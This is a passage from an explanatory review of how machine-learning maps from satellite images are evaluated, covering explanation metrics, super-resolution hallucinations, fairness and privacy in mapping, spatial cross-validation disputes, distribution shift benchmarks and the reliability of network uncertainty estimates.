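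Klotz and colleagues then tested five explanation methods with ten metrics on three datasets: Sentinel-2 images of ten European countries, very high-resolution images of Thailand, Indonesia and India, and Chinese satellite images with 4-metre pixels. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's decision, so they first had to check the metrics, which they did by adding noise to the images and to the networks' weights. A reliable metric should give nearly the same score after a minor disturbance and a clearly different one after a disturbance that changes the network's answer. They scored reliability from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the three datasets.

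| Group of metrics | What a good explanation should do | Reliability of the two metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Stay the same when the image barely changes | 0.79 and 0.68 |
| Randomization | Depend on the network's weights and on the class | 0.68 and 0.60 |
| Complexity | Concentrate on few pixels | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Mark pixels whose removal lowers the confidence | 0.60 and 0.56 |
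| Localization | Fall on the area with the right label | 0.52 and 0.51 |

The localization metrics fail because land-cover classes often fill the whole image. If every pixel is forest, every heat map lies entirely on forest and gets a perfect score. Complexity metrics have a similar problem because they reward concentrated heat maps, even when the class covers the whole image. For one forest image, an even heat map over all the trees scored 0.08 for concentration, while a misleading map that highlighted one small patch scored 0.47.

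GradCAM had the best average across the metrics and took about 0.1 seconds per explanation, while LIME, the slowest method, took 29 seconds. Klotz and colleagues recommend GradCAM as a general starting point and the robustness and randomization metrics for comparing methods.

The second recommendation needs some care, because Klotz and colleagues also scored a heat map of random numbers. On two of the three datasets, the random map beat all five real methods on one of the robustness metrics. On one of the randomization metrics, it beat them on all three datasets, scoring 0.96 to 0.98. A random map hardly changes, on average, when the image changes a little, and has nothing in common with the random map for another class. Klotz and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may still not measure what makes an explanation good. Their experiment did not test whether heat maps help people find a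 network's mistakes.

Most researchers do not measure the quality of their explanations. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 remote sensing publications in which only 16 used explanation metrics, while the vast majority judged explanations by eye. Ghamisi and colleagues add that current heat maps are often too abstract to understand directly.

A heat map is probably most useful for suggesting a test. If a few maps for "ship" highlight the water, the developer can collect 200 images of harbours without ships and count the false alarms. That count is evidence about the network, whichever explanation method produced the maps.

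### Detail that the satellite never saw

Super-resolution networks, which turn coarse images into finer ones, can invent realistic details called hallucinations. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe these on their group's web page, *Team*, as tiny artefacts that experts in the application cannot detect. Their worst case is a sharpened satellite image that shows a nuclear missile station where none exists. They recommend checking such output against other data sources and methods.

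The cause is partly that many different sets of fine pixels average to the same coarse pixel. Suppose a 10-metre pixel has a reflectance of 0.20, and a network must replace it with sixteen 2.5-metre pixels. Sixteen pixels of 0.20 fit the measurement, and so do twelve of 0.10 and four of 0.50. The first set might be a uniform field, and the second a darker field with a bright shed in any corner. Neighbouring pixels and images from other dates can rule out some of the possibilities, but often not all.

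Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turned this into a theory. For a given measurement, they consider all the realistic images that could have produced it, allowing for noise. If two of them differ by 0.4, any single answer must be at least 0.2 away from one of them, however good the network. They prove two results about the size of invented detail:

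- If a method returns only realistic images that agree with the measurement, it cannot insert a false detail larger than a limit set by the most different images that fit the same measurement.
- Small false details are inevitable if the method reacts too little to noise, or if its answers agree with the measurement and lie close together.

The limits can be computed without a fine-resolution image of the place, but the calculation requires a model of the sensor and a collection of realistic images. If the collection contains no sheds, the limits will not account for them. Iagaru and colleagues tested the limits on medical scans and satellite images.

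Such errors barely change ordinary scores. If a network adds a false structure of 5 by 5 pixels to an image of 256 by 256, and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.3, the RMSE for the whole image rises from zero to only about 0.006. Comparing several reconstructions of the same scene helps detect these errors if the reconstructions disagree. However, Iagaru and colleagues warn that a generative network can drift away from realistic images, and the spread among its outputs may then make a hallucination look certain.

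Researchers who work on ordinary photographs have proposed scores for invented detail. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts content that could not plausibly be present in the coarse image or that looks wrong beside the true fine image, including changes to the meaning of the scene. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check whether the sharpened image and the true fine image each support what the other shows. Because both approaches need the true fine image as a reference, they suit a developer who is choosing between networks, but not an analyst who sharpens an image because no finer one exists.

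It therefore seems unwise to rely on a sharpened image for evidence about a single object. Using one to map large fields is less risky, because the original pixels limit the error in the average over many pixels.

### The people in the picture

An accurate map can still do harm. Ghamisi and colleagues discuss maps of slums, whose residents may face exclusion or eviction once their neighbourhood is labelled a slum. They cite reports that the authorities evicted 30,000 people from Kibera in Nairobi in 2018 to build a road, though they do not say that a satellite map played a part. They also describe an initiative that used satellite images to collect evidence of mass atrocities, until its researchers realised that others could use the same data to find and harm people. Ghamisi and colleagues also warn of lenders or insurers who turn people away because of an indicator derived from satellite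 data, and call surveillance and warfare the most disturbing uses.

Measures that protect people can make the data less reliable. The Demographic and Health Surveys, for instance, interview households in poorer countries and publish approximate coordinates for each community. To protect the families, these coordinates can be off by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside. A researcher who pairs them with Sentinel-2 images may therefore be up to 200 pixels off in a town and 500 in the countryside. The shift is justified, but a network trained on these data to map poverty learns partly from images of the wrong places.

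Fairness can conflict with itself. Ghamisi and colleagues suggest checking whether a building detector works equally well in rich and poor neighbourhoods, and note that the mathematical definitions of fairness can contradict one another. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the building pixels in two districts and wrongly marks 5% of the other pixels as buildings in both. Each district has 1,000 pixels, of which 500 are buildings in the dense district and 100 in the sparse one:

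| | Dense district | Sparse district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building pixels found | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| False building pixels | 25 of 500 | 45 of 900 |
| Share of marked pixels that are buildings | 450 ÷ 475 = 95% | 90 ÷ 135 = 67% |

The detector has the same error rates in both districts, but a third of the pixels it marks in the sparse district are mistakes. Unless the detector were perfect, making that share equal in the two districts would require different error rates. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters more, and the answer may differ between delivering aid and collecting property tax.

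### Thresholds or only headings?

A metrologist or statistician could object that these lists consist of topics rather than requirements. The statement "the system should be robust" cannot be tested until someone specifies what the system must be robust to, and by how much.

Paolanti and colleagues give the most direct answer, because they want to make ethical compliance measurable. They wrote questions under five headings, such as how the model deals with unexpected inputs, and had a ten-member panel score a system from 0 to 10 under each heading. Their example is a method for mapping habitats in the Gola di Frasassi, a protected gorge in Italy, which used 308 field plots and 11 habitat classes. The method scored 8 for robustness, 8.5 for transparency, 7 for fairness, 6 for accessibility and 8 for sustainability, an average of 7.5.

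Paolanti and colleagues set no pass mark, so it is unclear whether an average of 7.5 is enough. An average can also hide a failure, since scores of 10, 10, 10, 7.5 and 0 would give the same result. The habitat study scored 7 for fairness although it did not describe how its makers monitored bias. Higher scores on the panel's scale were supposed to mean greater severity, but in the results they count as good. The case is also a weak test of the framework for deep learning, because the method classified habitats with functional data analysis, a statistical technique for curves over time. Paolanti and colleagues say that the tool should complement human judgement rather than replace it. They partly base it on a European checklist that is guidance, not law.

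Mei and colleagues report how networks perform under each disturbance, but not how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Under "integrity", Ghamisi and colleagues ask for user's and producer's accuracy for each class from an independent random sample, and for area estimates from reference points instead of pixel counts. This requirement follows the statisticians' method and is the most testable in any of the lists.

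The lack of a universal threshold is a minor fault in itself, since Tyukavina and colleagues also decline to name one for map accuracy. The user of a particular map can set it. Some demands, such as not publishing the locations of refugees, need no number. The more serious fault is that the lists rarely show how to turn a heading into a test.

A flood agency could do so by requiring that a network find at least 80% of flooded land in clear and in hazy images, and in informal settlements as well as in the rest of the city, which makes four separate tests. Finding 85 of 100 flooded reference points in one test would not be enough to show that the network meets the requirement, because the 95% interval reaches down to 78%, as it did for the clearing map. With 340 of 400 points, the interval is about 81.5% to 88.5%, and the network passes. The four tests would then need 1,600 flooded reference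 points, many in places that are hard for field crews to reach.

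## Does a benchmark score predict accuracy in a new place?

Few mapping teams can collect hundreds of reference points in every kind of place that matters to them. Most test their model on labelled data they already have and assume the score applies elsewhere.

Recent studies show that a benchmark score often doesn't predict accuracy in a new place. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a comparison for two global maps, one of soil nematodes (tiny worms) and one of specific leaf area (leaf area per gram of dry leaf). The R-squared was 0.46 for nematodes and 0.62 for leaf area when test points were chosen at random, but 0.19 and 0.30 when they were kept away from the training points.

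In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained networks on satellite images from one country and tested them in another, using 25 countries. They measured how much accuracy each network lost relative to one trained in the target country. For example, if the local network labels 60% of the images correctly and the network from the other country labels 42% correctly, the loss is 30%. The losses varied widely, and the distance between two countries predicted them poorly.

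Researchers agree that such drops occur. They disagree about which test gives the right number.

### Why a nearby test point flatters a model

Spatial autocorrelation arises because neighbouring places tend to have similar soil, rainfall and tree species, and often the same history of logging. Researchers measure it with a variogram, a graph of half the average squared difference between the values at pairs of plots against the distance between them. The curve rises and then levels off at the "range", the distance beyond which the similarity between two plots no longer depends on how far apart they are.

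If the biomass of plots 1 km apart has a correlation of 0.8, a program that ignores the satellite image and copies the value of a training plot 1 km away would have an average squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times the variance, and so an R-squared of 0.6. Where the nearest training plot is so far away that the correlation is zero, copying gives an R-squared of −1, which is worse than guessing the mean everywhere.

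In random cross-validation, a researcher splits the labelled data at random into, say, ten parts (folds), trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. If the labelled plots lie in dense clusters, nearly every test plot has a training plot close by, so a model can score well by doing something like copying the nearby plot's label.

Images have the same problem. Suppose a developer cuts a Sentinel-2 tile 110 km wide into about 1,800 patches, each 2.56 km wide, and sets aside a random 20% for testing. The chance that all eight neighbours of a test patch are also test patches is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. Almost every test patch therefore borders a training patch, and the two may show parts of the same field.

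### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) give the best-known demonstration in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They investigated why two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon showed opposite patterns in central Africa although both had good validation scores.

They combined reference data from more than 190,000 forest inventory plots in five countries, with 11.8 million measured trees, into about 60,000 pixels of 1 km. They then trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine variables measured by the MODIS satellite sensor and 27 environmental variables, such as climate and terrain. Biomass values were correlated with each other at distances up to about 120 km, and values of the predictors at distances up to 250 to 500 km.

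They then tested the same kind of model in two ways. In the spatial test, they grouped the pixels into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and held out one cluster at a time.

| Test | R-squared | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial, 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No predictors, always guessing the mean | | 82 |

Under random testing, the model's error was 31% lower than that of guessing the mean. Under spatial testing it was only 5% lower.

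Ploton and colleagues had to choose the size of the clusters, so they also measured how accuracy changed with distance from the training data. For each of 1,000 test pixels, they removed all training pixels within a given radius and retrained the model. The R-squared was 0.50 with no exclusion radius, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km.

In a further experiment, a random forest given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every radius. Ploton and colleagues also used the 36 variables to predict where a pixel was, and could do so to within about 25 km. The full model could therefore get its good score by using rainfall, slope and colour to infer a pixel's location, then predicting its biomass from that of nearby training pixels.

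Checking for spatial patterns in the errors that remain after fitting, as modellers often do, would not have revealed this, because the errors showed none after random testing.

### The case against spatial tests

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is an average over all its pixels, including those close to training plots. A spatial test leaves those pixels out, so it measures accuracy only on the hardest part of the map. Holding out whole blocks also removes entire environments from the training data. If the only mountain plots are in the held-out block, the test model is trained without any mountain data, while the final model is trained on all the plots.

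They also disagreed that autocorrelation invalidates a test. Like the map-accuracy statisticians, they argued that a random sample of the whole mapped area gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy even when the data are autocorrelated.

To test the argument, they needed a forest whose biomass was known everywhere, so they treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area in the Amazon basin as the truth. They then drew 500 training pixels, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, and compared each test's error estimate with the true error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

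| Test | Evenly spaced or random training pixels | Clustered training pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate random sample of 500 pixels | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Spatial cross-validation with blocks | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Spatial cross-validation with a 350 km buffer | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

The "true" forest in this simulation was the output of a model that used MODIS data, as were six of the predictors, so it was probably easier to predict than a real forest. This matters more for the size of the errors than for the comparison between the tests.

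The simulation supports Wadoux and colleagues on evenly spread data and Ploton and colleagues on the danger of random testing with clustered data. However, its clusters were scattered over the area to be mapped, and it did not include a map that extends into a region without plots.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, pointed out that the makers of global maps often merge whatever field data exist, so the points concentrate in Europe and North America and, within those, around a few heavily studied areas. Nobody is likely to collect a random sample of the world's soil by hand. Meyer and Pebesma therefore defended spatial tests for such data, provided the test resembles the task of making the map. They added that this is impossible if all the reference data come from one cluster.

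### Two different accuracies

Much of the quarrel comes from the two sides estimating different things. Suppose 70% of a biomass map lies close to inventory plots, with a typical error of 57 tonnes per hectare, and 30% lies far from any plot, with a typical error of 82. The error for the whole map is:

√(0.7 × 57² + 0.3 × 82²) = 65.5 tonnes per hectare

Random testing would give an error of about 57, and a test that used only distant points would give 82. Each figure is right for part of the map. A carbon accountant totaling the whole region needs an estimate of the overall error, 65.5, but a ranger in an unsampled district needs the 82. Ploton and colleagues made a map that would help the ranger. It uses each pixel's distance from the nearest reference pixel to show the R-squared to expect there.

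A third aim is to choose or understand a model. The finding that coordinates predict biomass as well as satellite data does is about the predictors, and it would be worth knowing even if the map were accurate. Wadoux and colleagues complained that nobody had defined what it means to validate a model as opposed to its map. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical answer, which is that developers use the test to choose which predictors and settings to keep. A developer who uses random testing may keep variables that only identify a location. The paper compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's unintended signals.

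### Making the test resemble the map

de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, a group that includes several of Wadoux's co-authors, looked for better estimates of whole-map accuracy from clustered data. Their simplest method keeps the random folds but gives each test point a weight. A point in a densely sampled area counts for little and a point in a sparsely sampled area for a lot.

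Suppose 900 plots lie in a tenth of the region and have a root-mean-square error of 20 tonnes per hectare. Another 100 plots lie in the rest of the region and have an error of 60. The unweighted error across all plots is √(0.9 × 20² + 0.1 × 60²), or about 27 tonnes per hectare. Weighting by area gives √(0.1 × 20² + 0.9 × 60²), or about 57.

They tested this weighting on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, again treating existing maps as the truth. For each of five sampling patterns, they drew 100 samples of about 5,000 points. They also tested two geostatistical methods that simulate the errors between the sampled points. Weighting and the simulation that lets errors grow where points are sparse were less biased than both random and spatial cross-validation for every pattern except the most extreme.

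That pattern applied the layout of the central African data to Europe, which left most of the area without points. Every method except spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated accuracy, and spatial cross-validation still had some bias. Weighting cannot help in areas without points. De Bruin and colleagues recommend random cross-validation for evenly spread points and weighting for moderately clustered ones. In the extreme case, they would collect more data or map a smaller area.

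Nearest-neighbour distance matching first measures how far each map pixel is from its nearest training point. It then looks for folds in which the test points are about as far from the nearest remaining training points. A version for large datasets tries many ways of grouping the points and keeps the one with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of distances. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the cumulative curves of the two sets.

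For example, suppose four typical map pixels are 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from the nearest training point. With random folds, the test points might be 1, 2, 3 and 4 km away, an average mismatch of 22.5 km. Folds made of whole districts might give 12, 18, 33 and 45 km, an average mismatch of 3 km, so the software would choose those. If the training points were evenly spread, the same procedure would choose folds close to random ones.

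Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation in 2026 and added a moderately biased pattern and one in which the model had to predict a new region. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered points. Random cross-validation was reliable only for random points, and spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic for all three. All three methods were too optimistic for the new region. The first author helped develop distance matching, but the code and data are public.

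| Method | What the score estimates | Where it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random cross-validation | Error at places as close to the training points as those points are to each other | Clustered points |
| Spatial cross-validation | Error at a distance from training data that the researcher chose | Maps with many pixels near training points |
| Weighted cross-validation | Average error over the map, corrected for uneven sampling | Maps with large unsampled gaps |
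| Distance matching | Average error over the map, at the distances the map requires | Maps that reach further than the data can imitate |

All sides now agree that a random sample of the mapped area is better than any form of cross-validation. Linnenbrink and colleagues treat cross-validation as a substitute when no such sample exists, and warn that its accuracy estimate becomes optimistic if the developer has also used it to tune the model.

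### The area of applicability

No test on existing data can measure a model's accuracy in a truly unfamiliar region, so one option is to leave such regions off the map. Meyer and Pebesma's *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) proposes drawing the boundary around an "area of applicability", where the cross-validation error holds on average. Whether a place falls inside depends on how unusual its predictor values are, regardless of its location.

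The calculation starts by putting all predictors on one scale, by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. It multiplies each predictor by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an irrelevant variable barely counts. For each map pixel, it then finds the nearest training point in this weighted space and divides the distance by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index:

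dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training point ÷ average distance between training points

Suppose rainfall has an importance of 3 in a model and greenness has an importance of 1. A pixel differs from its nearest training point by 2 standard deviations in rainfall and 1 in greenness. The weighted distance is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1. If the average weighted distance between training points is 4, the index is about 1.5.

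The threshold comes from the training data. The software computes the index for every training point, measuring distance only to points in other folds, because the model was trained on those folds when it was tested on that point. In the 2020 version, the threshold is the value that 95% of the training points fall below. If the threshold is 0.6, the pixel with an index of 1.5 is outside the area of applicability, and the map should show it in grey.

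Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% threshold after 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. With it, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, while the error outside was considerably higher.

The boundary of the area of applicability depends on the cross-validation folds. Random folds leave a close neighbour for nearly every point, which gives a low threshold, a good score and a small area. Spatial folds, which are made of separate regions, give a worse score that applies to a larger area. A producer who reports the score from random folds with the area from spatial folds would be combining incompatible results. In the 2026 simulation, the cross-validation scores matched the true errors more closely once Linnenbrink and colleagues left out pixels outside the area of applicability.

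The method can only use the predictors it has. Two forests with the same rainfall and greenness get the same index even if one has different species with much denser wood, and the model will be wrong about one of them. Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that relationships may differ in a new region without any sign of this in the available predictors. The index also works better for models that use a table of named variables than for networks that take in raw images. For those networks, researchers measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each image.

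### Deep networks and the worst region

The experiments above used random forests. For deep networks, much of the evidence comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts. In its main satellite task, a network classifies an image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 76,863 images from around the world, taken between 2002 and 2013, and a shifted test set of images from 2016 to 2018. Researchers report accuracy for each of five regions and emphasise the lowest, which is generally Africa's. Africa has fewer training images than any region except Oceania.

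An ordinary network correctly labelled 32.3% of the images in its worst region. A network that had also trained on images like those in the test set reached 48.6%, so the shift lowered accuracy by about 16 points. Three training methods designed to cope with shifts scored 30.0% to 31.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training. In a second satellite task, poverty mapping, the correlation between estimates and reference data fell from 0.60 to 0.45.

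The comparison with 48.6% differs from how most papers measure the drop. They compare the score on new places with the score on held-out data from the old ones. A lower score on the new places could then mean that the network is unprepared for them, that they are harder, or both.

*WILDS* gives a clear example, using close-up photographs of wheat instead of satellite images. A detector trained in Europe scored 77.1% on European fields and 51.2% on fields in North America and Australia. A second detector, trained on the European images and half of the images from the new fields, scored 63.3% on the other half, where the first scored 49.6%. The shift therefore explains about 14 of the 26 points lost, and much of the rest is due to harder images. At one site in Arizona, even the second detector scored only 49%.

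Larger pretrained networks have since raised the satellite scores. *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024) reports that CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, scored 68.5% on familiar data and 39.2% on shifted data after ordinary further training on the satellite task. Part of this 29-point gap is the difference between regions, because 68.5% is an average over all regions and 39.2% is for the worst one. The gap is therefore not directly comparable to the original 16 points.

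Comparing two scores for the same shifted images avoids this problem. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that an earlier method with a larger version of CLIP averaged 61.9% accuracy and reached 46.4% in the worst region. The paper's own method, which adapts the network with a few images from the new setting, raised the worst-region score to 46.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the highest worst-region accuracy among the methods it compares, using a smaller CLIP.

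So after five years, a much larger network does about as well in its worst region under the shift as the original network did without the shift. Pretraining on satellite images does not remove the problem either. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) reports that models pretrained this way often fail in environments that were rare in their pretraining data.

A benchmark can still help a developer choose between networks. *Accuracy on the Line* reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data, so the network that scores best on one usually does well on the other. Mei and colleagues found much less agreement when they added noise to aerial images, which suggests that the ranking changes more under some shifts than others. Even when the ranking is correct, a flood agency cannot tell from it whether the best network is accurate enough for the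 agency's own district.

This benchmark is also an imperfect test of accuracy in a new place, because its training images cover every region, including Africa. It measures the effect of later years and of sparse training data. The experiment with 25 countries is a closer test.

### Predicting the loss before using the network

Zhang and colleagues wanted to estimate that loss without labels from the target country, so they used optimal transport, which pairs the images of two countries so that the total dissimilarity within the pairs is as small as possible. If most images in Brazil have a close match in the United States, the two countries are close by this measure, even though they are far apart on the map.

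They tried several measures of dissimilarity and compared the distances with the measured losses on 152,196 satellite images. The best single measure used GeoCLIP, a network trained on photographs posted online to turn a latitude and longitude into a description of what the place is like. This measure did not use the satellite images, and its distances had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the losses. Geographic distance was the weakest predictor across their datasets, because models transfer well between some countries that are far apart.

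A rank correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in the ranks unexplained. It is strong enough to help decide which countries' data to train on, but not to replace a test. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing training data by these distances improved accuracy in new places. They included only countries with plenty of training images because they needed a local network for comparison, so the result may not hold for the countries with the least data.

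Distance matching usually uses distances in kilometres. These may be a fair stand-in for prediction difficulty within one forest region, but they seem not to be between countries. The software can match distances between predictor values instead.

### Do satellite data need tests of their own?

Rolf and colleagues argue in *Mission Critical* that satellite data are a distinct kind of data and researchers should stop borrowing methods and tests designed for ordinary photographs. Two of them also worked on the country experiment.

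The evidence that satellite images need methods of their own is mixed. The three training methods that failed on the satellite task in *WILDS* also failed on nearly all the other tasks, including text and molecules, so their failure isn't evidence that satellite images are a special case. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures and still improved the satellite scores a great deal. In the country experiment, a location network trained on people's photographs predicted the losses on satellite images better than one trained on satellite images.

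However, those satellite images have only three colour bands, which makes them unusually similar to photographs. Success on them is weak evidence of how well a model will work on radar images or Sentinel-2's thirteen bands.

The argument for separate tests is stronger. Unlike the developer of a photo classifier, who cannot list the pictures that people will upload next year, a mapmaker knows every pixel of the map in advance, along with its position, its date and usually its climate and terrain. The mapmaker can therefore calculate how far each pixel is from the training data before releasing the map. A random split does not use this information. A benchmark that publishes the place and date of every image, rather than only the images and a single score, lets its users hold out the regions, years or sensors that resemble their own task.

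## Can a network's own uncertainty estimates be believed?

A mapmaker with no reference points in a new region may want to rely on the network's uncertainty estimate for each pixel. These estimates are hard to check because the true uncertainty of a prediction is usually unknown. Suppose a network estimates a forest's height at 20 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and a field crew measures 24 m. The 3 m figure may still be right, since normally distributed errors with that standard deviation exceed 4 m nearly one time in five.

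Researchers therefore check groups of predictions, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group, as they did for the pixels in Finland and Ghana.

Wang and colleagues got around this by building datasets whose uncertainty they could calculate. They simulated the biomass of single trees and rendered aerial images of buildings in Berlin. Their third dataset consists of satellite scenes of cities, each with ten expert votes that show how ambiguous its label is.

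### Simulated trees

For the biomass dataset, Wang and colleagues treated the equation for tropical trees as exactly true. They drew realistic diameters and heights, calculated the biomass, and then added random errors to the diameters and heights, with a standard deviation between 1% and 20% of each value. Because they knew both the equation and the errors, they could calculate how much the true biomass varies among trees with similar recorded sizes. They used this variation as the reference for the network's uncertainty.

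A small four-layer network learned to predict the biomass and its spread, using a loss that is lowest when the spread equals the typical error. The R-squared of the uncertainty compares the predicted spread with the reference, just as the R-squared of the biomass compares predicted and true biomass.

| Noise in diameter and height | R-squared of the biomass | R-squared of the uncertainty | Typical error of the uncertainty, relative to its average |
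| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.998 | −55 | 999% |
| 5% | 0.997 | 0.02 | 134% |
| 10% | 0.989 | 0.97 | 23% |
| 15% | 0.967 | 0.78 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.956 | 0.39 | 96% |

A score of −55 means that the squared errors in the network's uncertainty estimates were 56 times as large as if it had given every tree the average true uncertainty. Giving every tree an uncertainty of zero would have scored about −0.6, so the network must have greatly overstated the uncertainty. A user who discarded the predictions it rated as uncertain would have thrown away very accurate ones.

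The uncertainty estimates were good at 10% noise, but someone with real data would not know which row of the table applied. A high biomass score does not show that the uncertainty estimates are reliable, since that score was highest where the uncertainty estimates were worst. A second method, which also received the size of the input noise, showed the same pattern, scoring −48 at 1% noise, 0.98 at 10% and 0.49 at 20%.

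Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the overestimated uncertainty. They cite an earlier argument that the usual loss suits neither very low nor very high noise, and they think the network mixes data uncertainty with model uncertainty. At 1% noise, the true uncertainty is only about 2.2% of the biomass, but the network's typical error was 5.8% of the average biomass. The network learns its spread from its own errors, so it treats its imperfect fit as noise in the data. This would make the spread about three times too large, which only partly explains an error of 999%. The training method may have added to the error, because it switched off a random tenth of the network's units at each step, which made the training errors larger.

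If imperfect fit is the problem, more training data should help. With sixteen times as much data at 10% noise, the typical error in the biomass fell from 14.0% to 10.4%, but the error in the uncertainty fell only from 23.3% to 20.9%. For the second method, the error in the uncertainty rose from 20.3% to 22.0% with four times as much data, then fell to 19.4% with sixteen times as much. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network needs far more data to learn the uncertainty than to learn the quantity itself.

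The estimated uncertainty did rise with the noise level, with a correlation above 0.95 for about 90% of the trees. This is encouraging for ranking predictions by uncertainty, although each correlation rests on only five noise levels. The task was also much easier than mapping a forest from space, since the network had only two inputs and the right answer was a smooth curve.

### Buildings in Berlin and scenes with ten votes

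For the building dataset, Wang and colleagues rendered 10,000 aerial images from 3D models of Berlin. They disturbed each image with two kinds of random pixel noise and with camera tilts, each at four strengths, and made 50 versions for each setting, for a total of 6 million images.

No equation links an image to a building outline, so the reference had to come from a network. They trained one on clean images, ran it on the 50 disturbed versions of each scene and measured how much its output varied as an entropy, which is higher when the output is less certain. The table shows the reference at the strongest disturbance of each kind, alongside the estimates of two common methods.

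| Disturbance | Reference | Bayesian network | Test-time augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.58 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| Poisson noise, as in low light | 1.64 | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| Camera tilt | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

Both methods overstated the uncertainty in every row, slightly for camera tilt but by 39% and 64% for Poisson noise. Wang and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.9996 for the Bayesian network under Poisson noise, but this is the squared correlation, which only measures whether the estimate rises in step with the reference. The formula used for the trees would give an R-squared of 0.66.

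The reference itself may be unreliable because the network behind it was trained only on clean images. Noisy images were unfamiliar to it, so some of the variation in its output may be model uncertainty. Wang and colleagues believe they kept this part small by training on a lot of data, but they acknowledge that an inaccurate reference model mixes model uncertainty with data uncertainty.

The third dataset contains Sentinel images of ten European cities, each showing an area 320 m wide. Experts sorted the images into 17 local climate zones, casting ten independent votes on each labelled area, and the labels reached a confidence of 85%. The votes do not give the true uncertainty of a network's prediction, since ten experts could agree about a neighbourhood for which the prediction is uncertain, for instance one that looks unlike those in the training data.

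The votes did help with training. A network normally learns from the majority label, so a scene with seven votes for one zone and three for another counts as a certain example of the first. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the network learned from the vote shares instead (70% and 30% in this example). Its accuracy hardly changed, but its expected calibration error fell from 9.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Part of the overconfidence therefore came from training on majority labels, which leave out the experts' disagreement.

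### Tests on real satellite data

With real images, researchers can only test whether uncertainty estimates are useful or whether they match the errors. Rey and colleagues tested for usefulness on crops and forests. They compared three network designs, each as a single network, an ensemble of five, and a network that samples several plausible maps.

The most useful result is that the ensembles produced the best maps but were no better than single networks at finding misclassified pixels. Disagreement among the five ensemble members was a poor indicator of these errors. The best measure was also the simplest, 1 minus the highest class probability. Switching to a transformer improved error detection much more than switching to an ensemble.

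Rey and colleagues also added noise to parts of the images. The uncertainty estimates revealed the damaged pixels only when the noise was much stronger than in training. Rey and colleagues recommend setting aside a test set just for uncertainty, because the results varied between designs and datasets. They do not report a test on a region excluded from training. The French data covered several parts of the country, and the forest data were global.

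Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, looked at four tasks with faulty labels, each for a different reason:

- **Land cover in ten European countries:** national agencies had made the labels in different ways.
- **Landslides in Japan:** the outlines that experts drew in the field did not line up exactly with the radar images.
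- **Volcanoes worldwide:** disturbances in the atmosphere can look like movement of the ground.
- **Wildfires in Greece:** a dangerously dry day on which nothing happened to catch fire counts as a day of low danger.

Their networks output a mean and a variance for each class score, so they can assign higher uncertainty to images that are hard to label. This improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on most tasks. For volcanoes, it rose from 0.44 to 0.52 with one network design and from 0.34 to 0.50 with another, but fell slightly with a third.

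Kondylatos and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by removing the most uncertain tenth of the test samples, then the next tenth and so on, and calculating the average loss on the remaining samples each time. If the estimates are informative, the loss should fall at each of the nine steps. It fell at all nine for land cover and wildfires, at seven for landslides and at only four for volcanoes.

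Only the volcano task was tested in locations that were not in the training data, 12 in all. That could explain the poor result, but Kondylatos and colleagues point to the test set, which has 6,990 images without ground movement and 547 with it. After the first half of the samples was removed, most of those left were easy, so the loss had little room to fall. One test is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

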